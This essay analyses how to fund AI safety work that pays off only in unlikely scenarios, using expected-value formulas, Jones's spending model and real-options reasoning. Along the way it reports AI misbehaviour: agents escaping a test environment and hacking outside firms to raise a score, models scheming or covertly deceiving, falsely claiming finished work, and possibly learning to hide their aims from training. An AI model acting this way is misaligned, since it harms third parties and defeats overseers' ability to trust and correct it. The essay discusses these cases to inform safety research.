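# Funding AI safety work that pays off only in unlikely scenarios

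## What it means for safety work to pay off only in some scenarios

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with faults people encounter every day, such as a chatbot falsely reporting that it finished a task. Contingent safety work is research or infrastructure whose value comes mostly from scenarios that may never occur. Funders have to pay for it before knowing whether the scenario will occur, and they may never find out whether the money did any good.

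Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are one example. These are changes to AI chips, or to the software running on them, that let outsiders verify or limit what the chips' owner does with them. HEMs would matter most if the United States and China wanted a treaty to avoid an AI arms race and needed a way to verify compliance. They also have uses without a treaty. *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, published in 2025 by Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises donors, mentions enforcing American export controls on chips and protecting AI models against theft.

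Pause capacity is the technical, legal and diplomatic means to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. It is useful if progress outruns people's ability to control the resulting systems and governments decide to act. Otherwise it has little value beyond providing some better information about what AI companies are doing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of those companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build this capacity. The signatories wanted the option to slow development later and were not asking for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

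The last example is defence against scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend while hiding this from them. Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, names three ingredients: aims that differ from the developer's, consistent pursuit of those aims across situations, and enough knowledge of its own situation to act on them. Tests and training methods against scheming serve their purpose if a capable model ever has all three. If none does, they may still make ordinary models somewhat more honest.

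People disagree about how unlikely these scenarios are. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described seriously harmful scheming as a future risk and reported no evidence that the models then in public use could suddenly start doing it. Ten months later, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside firms to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident made loss of control harder to treat as remote, although hacking for a test score is different from having a hidden long-term aim. That same month, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said experts' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy civilisation were split between 2–20 percent and more than 90 percent, a remark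 included in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. For anyone who accepts the higher estimate, this work hardly depends on an unlikely scenario.

### The basic formula

The simplest way to value contingent work is to multiply the chance of needing it by the good it would then do, and subtract the cost:

**expected net value = p × e × L − c**

Here p is the probability that the scenario occurs, and L is the loss it would bring if nobody had done the work. Conditional effectiveness, e, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, by which the work reduces the loss, or the chance of loss, if the scenario occurs. The cost, c, is paid whether or not the scenario occurs. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same formula to hijackings like those of 11 September 2001, with the probability of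 a successful attack as p and the reduction in risk as e.

In a hypothetical case, a scenario has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would cost $100 billion. A $400 million research programme would prevent 20 percent of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.20 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, which leaves a net value of $600 million. The net value would be lower if these estimates were too generous.

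| Case | p | e | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 5% | 20% | $1,000 million | +$600 million |
| True p is half the estimate | 2.5% | 20% | $500 million | +$100 million |
| True e is half the estimate | 5% | 10% | $500 million | +$100 million |
| Both are half the estimate | 2.5% | 10% | $250 million | −$150 million |

Because p and e are multiplied, overestimating either by a factor of two causes the same error, but people tend to argue about p and take e for granted. A standard budgeting rule in the security industry leaves e out altogether. Under this rule, a shop with a 10 percent yearly chance of a $10,000 robbery should spend $1,000 a year on security. Schneier on Security's *Security ROI* (2008) points out that this assumes the $1,000 eliminates the chance of robbery. If a lock only halves the chance, it is worth $500 a year.

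When nobody can estimate p with confidence, an analyst can calculate the p at which the spending would break even. That figure is c ÷ (e × L), or 2 percent in the invented case. Solving for e instead gives c ÷ (p × L), or 8 percent. Stewart and Mueller used this method on two American precautions against hijacking. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, cost $13.5 million a year and were worth having if an otherwise successful attack would happen more than once every 200 years. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and were worth having only if there would be more than two such attacks every year. Knowing how likely hijackings are is therefore not enough to tell which precaution is worth the money.

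### Unlikely to happen, to work, or to find a user

A critic who calls a project a long shot may mean that p, the probability of the scenario in which the work would pay off, is low. The researchers' skill does not affect this probability.

The critic may instead mean that the work will probably fail. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an assessment that HEMs are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. Longview Philanthropy expects that even after HEMs are deployed, a rival state willing to break the rules openly could probably tamper with the chips successfully. It sees more promise against states that would cheat only if they expected to escape detection. A treaty scenario in which the rival would break the rules openly therefore has a low e, however likely the treaty is.

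A tool may also work but go unused, and the capacity to pause AI development is the obvious example. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Experts whom Nolan cites doubt that any single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer joint restraint. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July hacking incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. But a halt at one firm after its own accident is weak evidence that several firms and two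 governments would stop together.

The value of e depends on both whether the tool works and whether people use it. Let s be the chance that the work produces a functioning tool, u the chance that people use it when the scenario comes, and r the share of the loss it removes if they do. Then e = s × u × r. The 20 percent in the invented case could be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8. If u drops to 0.1, e falls to 4 percent and the expected benefit to $200 million, and the programme loses money even though the scenario is as likely as before and the engineering as good. A low s calls for better research or several designs at once, while a low u calls for laws and agreements made in advance. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for much the same thing, in the form of rules that bind every company at the same time, with some way of verifying that all of them comply.

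A subtler mistake is to estimate e using today's odds rather than the odds given that the scenario happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers think controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the scenario has a 9 percent probability and the programme would remove 5 percent of the loss. If it is easy, the scenario has a 1 percent probability and the programme would remove 35 percent. The averages are 5 percent and 20 percent, as before, and multiplying them gives the same $1 billion. But if the scenario happens, there is a 90 percent chance that control is hard. Effectiveness given the scenario is therefore 0.9 × 5 percent plus 0.1 × 35 percent, or 8 percent, which is exactly the break-even figure, so the programme's net value is zero rather than $600 million.

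Contingent safety work seems especially likely to be needed in situations that make it hard to do. If models scheme, the usual training methods have probably failed, and a pause may be most needed when the AI race is fiercest.

### Pure and mixed work

Contingent work lies on a scale. At the pure end it is worthless unless the scenario occurs. At the mixed end it also earns something in ordinary times, and the formula gains a term, b, for that benefit:

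**expected net value = p × e × L + b − c**

If the hypothetical programme brought $150 million of everyday benefit, its break-even probability would fall from 2 percent to 1.25 percent. If the everyday benefit reached the programme's full cost of $400 million, the programme would be worth funding at any probability, including zero.

Mixed work is easier to fund mostly because people who disagree about the scenario can still agree to support it, and because its everyday benefit arrives early enough for a funder to point to. Backers of pure work have to persuade others of their estimate of p, then wait to see whether the work pays off.

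The capacity to pause AI development pays off almost only in scenarios where it is used. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories thezvi quotes, acknowledged this about international coordination: "Maybe we never need to use it." He also wanted more public information about how companies train their models and use them internally, which would help policymakers with or without a slowdown.

Defences against scheming are more mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests built to expose scheming, the training cut the rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. In separate conversations resembling everyday use, it cut the rate of deception, typically claiming to have done work that the model had not done, from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. OpenAI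 cautions against comparing the two reductions because it measured them differently. Customers benefit from the drop in everyday deception even if no model ever schemes.

HEMs are the most clearly mixed of the three examples, though their everyday use can make the case for them look stronger than it is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a mechanism need not be internationally trustworthy to enforce one country's export controls, and predicts that checks on exported chips will be among the earliest applications. For a treaty, China would have to trust the device as well. So a chip that satisfies American customs officials may have a substantial b but an e near zero for the treaty scenario that motivated many of its supporters. A funder who cares about the treaty needs to ask whether the money is going toward a device China would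 trust or only toward one that enforces export controls.

### Judging a project that nobody turned out to need

Suppose the funder of the invented programme spends the $400 million and the scenario never happens. The funder had estimated a 95 percent chance of this. Funding the programme was still a good decision if the estimates of p, e, L and c were reasonable given what anyone could know at the time.

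People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the relevant odds, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose heart surgery that kills 8 percent of patients but relieves pain and adds years of life. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 online participants, found the same effect.

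Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can reveal something about what the decision maker knew, and that over a series of similar decisions they can correct a mistaken probability. A single scenario's failure to occur corrects very little. If the funder said 5 percent and a critic said 0.1 percent, it shifts the odds in the critic's favour by a factor of only 1.05. A funder who had backed work on twenty independent scenarios, each with a 5 percent chance, would see none of them occur about 36 percent of the time. With sixty scenarios, that figure would drop below 5 percent, so if none occurred, the funder would have reason to doubt the estimates. AI safety funders have no such run of independent cases to learn from, since most of their scenarios depend on the same few facts about how AI develops.

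The same reasoning can also excuse waste, as it did with the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The world spent as much as $500 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, observes that advocates of the repairs could always credit them for the lack of failures, so they ran little risk of being blamed for overspending. But Italy and other countries that had done little had no serious trouble either. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He bases this on evidence available by mid-1999 as well as on the outcome, so it is a fair criticism of the decision.

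Success can be just as hard to see. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-depleting chemicals. A critic cited the old warnings about skin cancer as an exaggeration, but the disaster was averted partly because governments had heeded them. A 2010 letter in the *BMJ*, *Preventing iatrogenic pandemics of panic. Do it in a NICE way*, called global plans against two influenza outbreaks largely a waste of money, noting that both had caused little suffering. The mildness of the outbreaks alone doesn't show that the plans were wasteful. The letter's other point, that doctors already knew a good deal about influenza viruses, is the relevant kind of evidence.

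It is less clear whether the lack of accountability raises or lowers spending. Y2K led to overspending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found the reverse for natural disasters in the United States, where voters rewarded presidents' parties for relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 of later damage. More recent research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, suggests that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparation. A plausible explanation for the difference between Y2K and natural disasters is who expects to be blamed. Y2K had a fixed date, and American managers feared lawsuits if their systems failed on it, while politicians who neglect flood preparation may be out of office when the flood comes.

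Contingent AI work will often lack a comparison group, because a worldwide slowdown or a lost chance at a treaty happens only once. Quiggin recommends officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus, and seriously evaluating preventive programmes afterwards. Both work better if the funder has written down p, e, L and c beforehand. Parts of e can also be tested before any scenario arrives. For example, Longview Philanthropy proposed paying teams to attack chip security mechanisms and show whether they hold. Work on scheming is harder to test because, as OpenAI acknowledges, training that removes a model's hidden aims and training that teaches it to hide them better can produce the same test results.

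## How much cost-benefit analysis says to spend

A funder using the formula p × e × L − c needs a figure for L, the loss. When the loss is human lives, American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount policymakers will spend per expected death averted, which is about $10 million. Economists estimate it from how people treat small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to avert one expected death.

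In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford University applies this figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). The money would protect all of a person's remaining years, so Jones spreads it over the two decades in which the catastrophe might happen, which gives about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is an upper limit on spending because it is the value of removing the whole risk.

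Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He grants that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises the more serious difference that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk consists of.

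### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of T years comes a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y**

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. The person is selfish, so people not yet born count for nothing. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in either use. Economists call this the first-order condition:

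**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V**

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how far one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. Jones rearranges this into a rule of thumb:

**safety spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life**

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious guess, along with a 1 percent risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000). The product of these three numbers is 1.8 percent.

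A fuller answer requires an assumption about how the risk responds to money. Let δ₀ be the risk with no spending, φ the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ the fraction of that removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. After spending z years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

**δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]**

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625 percent. With these numbers, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

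| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
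| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology for reducing risk can lower the best share of GDP to spend. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best share falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed. Counting the welfare of one future generation, no larger than the present one, nearly doubles the best share.

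Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the initial risk between 0 and 2 percent and the removable share between none and all of it. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65.1 percent of the runs, and the best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, spending at least 1 percent was best in 86.5 percent of the runs. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson, "I can’t tell you exactly what the right number is," but said it was far above current spending.

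In 33.1 percent of the original runs, the best amount was zero. Jones derives an approximate rule for these cases. Let W be the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending nothing is best if

**ξ × T × W < 1**

W is 0.6 in the baseline, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The left side would drop to 0.6 if money were one-fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. In either case the person should spend nothing.

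### Counting the cost of all ten years

The baseline result fails a simple check against Jones's own value of a statistical life, $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Even the first $85,000 of that spending, equal to one year's GDP per person, buys a reduction worth only $25,000.

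The problem seems to be mismatched units in the working paper. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, T drops out of the rule for spending nothing. The left side is then 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

A higher risk would again justify large budgets. When the cost is counted in full over a ten-year period, the optimal spending in the model equals what Jones reports for a risk one tenth as large. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk would justify 15.8 percent. But the 1 percent risk that Jones presents as a conservative starting point would not justify a large budget unless spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes. The size of the risk therefore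 matters much more than his headline finding suggests.

### What experts think the risk is

Jones cites a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something like it on most versions of the question, and 10 percent on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Estimates by the philosophers Toby Ord (2020) and Joseph Carlsmith (2021) are also often cited. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events). In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave their estimates.

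| Who and when | Outcome | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | Within a century | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Same | 2070 | Over 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2050; 2100 | 0.73%; 2.13% (medians) |
| Specialists, 2022 | Same | 2050; 2100 | 5%; 12% (medians) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar | 100 years or no date, depending on the question | 5%; 10% on one question (medians) |
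| Attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median); range 5–95% |

The 2026 figure is the highest partly because people who think the risk is large are more likely to attend such a meeting. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, who complained that many of the 2023 survey's questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Comparing forecasting skill doesn't settle which figure to believe, because the superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

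More recent surveys have asked about concern instead of probability. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) polled more than 4,000 AI researchers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, a member of the same team, concluded that they mostly are not. That is compatible with a 5 percent median, since someone can believe in such a risk and still worry more about something else. National security professionals seem more alarmed. In the survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

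For a spending decision, when the risk occurs matters as much as how large it is. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about half a percent per decade. With costs counted in full, Jones's baseline supports no spending until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent per decade. If the same 5 percent all fell in the next ten years, the model would support spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. All the estimates in the table predate the July 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI, and nobody has asked the same people the tournament's questions again since then.

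### An argument that leaves out the far future

Many advocates of reducing catastrophic risks are longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. They often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so preventing it is worth almost any price. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot use this reasoning and do not need it to justify spending on preventing catastrophes.

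They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates, they calculate a 1.85 percent chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade. They propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion and expect it to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points.
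- Across 330 million Americans, that averts 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Treating the whole benefit as arriving after ten years, and discounting it by 7 percent a year, leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though most of these assumptions count against it. Americans already alive would gain about 80 percent of the life-years saved, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

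Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to buy even tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists have a moral duty to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people will pay to protect themselves, and American agencies have had to apply it to major regulations since the Reagan administration. It can also include what citizens would pay out of concern for future generations. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges for survivors.

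Shulman and Thornley also argue that spending no more than cost-benefit analysis justifies gives up little safety, because each precaution leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, and the other then cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

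The democratic argument is persuasive against extreme sacrifice, but it does not show that voters want to spend as much as the value of a statistical life (VSL) implies. That value is inferred from how people deal with small risks to themselves. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that applying it to extinction treats the end of humanity as the sum of individual deaths, and that American spending on asteroid defence implies a much lower figure.

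The argument is also meant for governments, and AI safety work has to pass a harder test to win over a donor who can spend money anywhere. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised Jones's results and drew the objection that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 200,000 lives for $1 billion. To save as many in expectation among the world's 8 billion people, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000. An American agency using a $10 million VSL would need to save only 100 Americans in expectation to justify the same spending, which takes a reduction of 1 in 3.4 million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following standard government practice to persuade policymakers, not ranking charities. That is a fair defence of Jones, but a donor still has to compare AI safety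 work with those charities.

### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how much AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe. Jones acknowledged this in slides from August 2025, where he followed the $100,000 calculation with "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" In his model, he assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. In the simulations, he drew that fraction at random from 0 to 99 percent. This shows how the answer varies with effectiveness, but no evidence supports the range.

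Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours and differ in everything we are unsure of. They say the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. The bar looks higher when compared with their estimate of the total risk, which is 1.85 percent. A reduction of 0.1 points would remove about 5 percent of that risk, and their preferred 0.5 points would remove 27 percent.

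The two calculations also give very different costs for the same reduction in risk. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, $1 trillion buys a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, that reduction costs a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion. Some of this gap arises because the calculations cover different risks. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI, out of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, where governments have a better idea of what to buy, so their total is weak evidence about AI spending. On their figures, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

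Critics doubt the money would achieve even that much. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, wrote that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, most research spending has an e near zero, and the real cost of safety is lost economic growth. He may be too pessimistic about both research and the chance of a slowdown. The training by OpenAI and Apollo Research did reduce covert behaviour, although nobody knows whether that would prevent a catastrophe, and "Pacing the Frontier" has since shown some support inside the AI companies for a possible slowdown.

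Spending could also increase the risk, which Jones rules out by assuming that the risk always falls as spending rises. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending separately from AI development. For example, research that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which could speed up the race between companies. People who work on AI risk already accuse one another of having made it worse, and a sudden, large increase in funding could go to projects that increase the risk.

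Spending is much harder to justify if it might do harm. In the August slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of GDP. With 340 million American lives valued at $10 million each, spending that much breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. If a programme has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and otherwise does nothing, the expected reduction is 0.006 points, twice what is needed. If the other 40 percent is instead a chance of raising the risk by 0.01 points, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points, and the programme is not worth its cost even though it will probably help.

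The best reply to these critics is that the first few billion dollars are still easy to justify. The world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. In a field that small, some of the best projects probably still lack funding. Jones's formula doesn't account for this, since it makes the first billion dollars barely more productive than the hundredth. Lashkari, despite his doubts, urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. The reply supports spending several times the 2024 amount on carefully chosen work. It gives much weaker support to a budget of hundreds of billions, most of which would have to go to projects nobody has yet described.

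Even when the total is justified, a funder still has to work out which projects to choose. Suppose $100 billion pays for two projects. One costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $340 billion. The other costs $90 billion and lowers it by 0.001 points, worth $34 billion. Their combined benefits far exceed their combined cost, but the second project loses $56 billion. Chip mechanisms, pause capacity and defences against scheming each need their own estimates of p and e, and Jones's model does not allow for separate estimates.

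In Jones's model, the person also chooses at the start how much to spend, before learning more about the danger. Lashkari notes that people learn about a likely disaster over time, as they make decisions about adopting the technology. A funder could start with $1 billion, see which projects fail or backfire, and then decide about the next $10 billion. That would limit the harm from bad projects, if enough time remained to build whatever proved necessary.

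## Paying now for the ability to act later

A funder who spends $1 billion first can learn from what it achieves before deciding about the next $10 billion. The formula p × e × L − c leaves out the value of this chance to learn, which economists estimate using real-options theory. The theory began with the question of when to postpone spending. Applied to AI, it favours early spending in some cases and delay in others, and people on opposite sides of the argument over regulation cite it.

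### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) has an example in which a firm can pay $1,600 for a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10 percent, building now has an expected net value of $600, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected net value is $773 in today's money, so being able to wait is worth the extra $173.

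The gain comes from avoiding the bad outcome. Let V be the value, in today's money, of building next year: $1,545 if the price rises and −$455 if it falls. A firm that must fix next year's decision today can get only the average of the two, or zero if it decides not to build. A firm that decides after seeing the price gets V when V is positive and zero when it is not. Writing E for an average weighted by probability, the two-period formula is

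**value of learning first = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)**

In the example, this gain is about $227. It can never be negative, because a firm with more information can still do what it would have done without that information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described the gain in 1974 while studying irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value.

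Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the quasi-option value is positive, because delay has a cost. If the firm waits, it gives up a $200 sale but saves about $145 by paying for the factory later, a net cost of about $55. Subtracting that from the quasi-option value of $227 leaves the $173 net gain from waiting, allowing for rounding. If this year's sale were worth $500, the firm should build at once.

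People will want to delay whichever decision they think is hard to undo. That could be building an advanced AI system, if they think it could escape human control for good, or passing a law, if they think a bad one would stay on the books for decades.

### What the ability to act is worth

A real option is the ability, but not the duty, to take a costly action later. Its holder pays for it now and exercises it by taking the action. Pause capacity is an example, since governments would pay for it today and might never order a slowdown.

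The formula p × e × L − c misses the cost of exercise, which for a slowdown could be much larger than the cost of preparing for it. It also misses the chance that leaders act when they should not have. Adding both gives

**value = p × u × (r × L − X) − (1 − p) × f × X − c**

As before, u is the chance that people use the tool if the scenario occurs, and r is the share of the loss the tool removes when used. X is the cost of acting, and f is the chance that leaders act needlessly if the scenario does not occur. The formula assumes the tool works.

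Suppose, for illustration, that the capacity costs $1 billion and the scenario has a 5 percent chance of occurring. Acting would cost $20 billion and avert 30 percent of a $200 billion loss, or $60 billion. If leaders act half the time when they should, the expected net benefit of acting is 0.05 × 0.5 × (60 − 20), or $1 billion, so the capacity breaks even. If there is also a 1 percent chance that leaders act needlessly when the scenario doesn't occur, this adds an expected cost of 0.95 × 0.01 × $20 billion, or $0.19 billion, and the capacity costs more than it is expected to return.

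| Chance of scenario | Leaders act when they should | Leaders act needlessly | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | Never | +$1.00 billion |
| 5% | Half the time | Never | 0 |
| 5% | Half the time | 1% | −$0.19 billion |
| 5% | 60% of the time | 1% | +$0.01 billion |
| 10% | Half the time | 1% | +$0.82 billion |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss can make the capacity more valuable. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be $40 billion or $360 billion, and leaders learn which before deciding whether to act. The average loss is still $200 billion. In the smaller disaster, acting would avert $12 billion at a cost of $20 billion, so they decline. In the larger one, acting would gain a net $88 billion. The average gain from having the option rises from $40 billion to $44 billion, and a capacity that previously broke even (with no needless action) is now worth $0.1 billion.

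People sometimes call any staged decision a real option, which makes it sound more valuable than it is. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a real option requires a credible right to act, a limit on what the holder can lose, and a real decision to make later. Pause capacity only partly meets these conditions. A monitoring system without legal authority gives no one the right to slow anything down. The possible loss also exceeds the $1 billion purchase price, because a needless slowdown would cost another $20 billion.

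### When the money has to come first

If the danger became clear early enough, buyers of the hypothetical capacity could wait and spend the $1 billion only in the 5 percent of cases that call for it. Assuming leaders would act in half of those cases and never needlessly, waiting would be worth 0.05 × (20 − 1), or $0.95 billion, compared with zero for buying now.

Waiting to fund a capacity until it is clearly needed works only if there is still time to build it. Build time is how long the capacity takes to create, and warning time is how long passes between the need becoming clear and the harm occurring. If the warning time is shorter than the build time, funders have to pay before anyone knows whether the need is real. If it is longer, waiting may be better.

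Nobody knows the warning time in advance, so the choice between buying now and waiting depends on how likely the warning is to come in time. In the most favourable case, where leaders always act when they should and never needlessly, buying now is worth $1 billion and waiting is worth $1.95 billion multiplied by the chance of a timely warning. Buying now is better when that chance is below about 51 percent.

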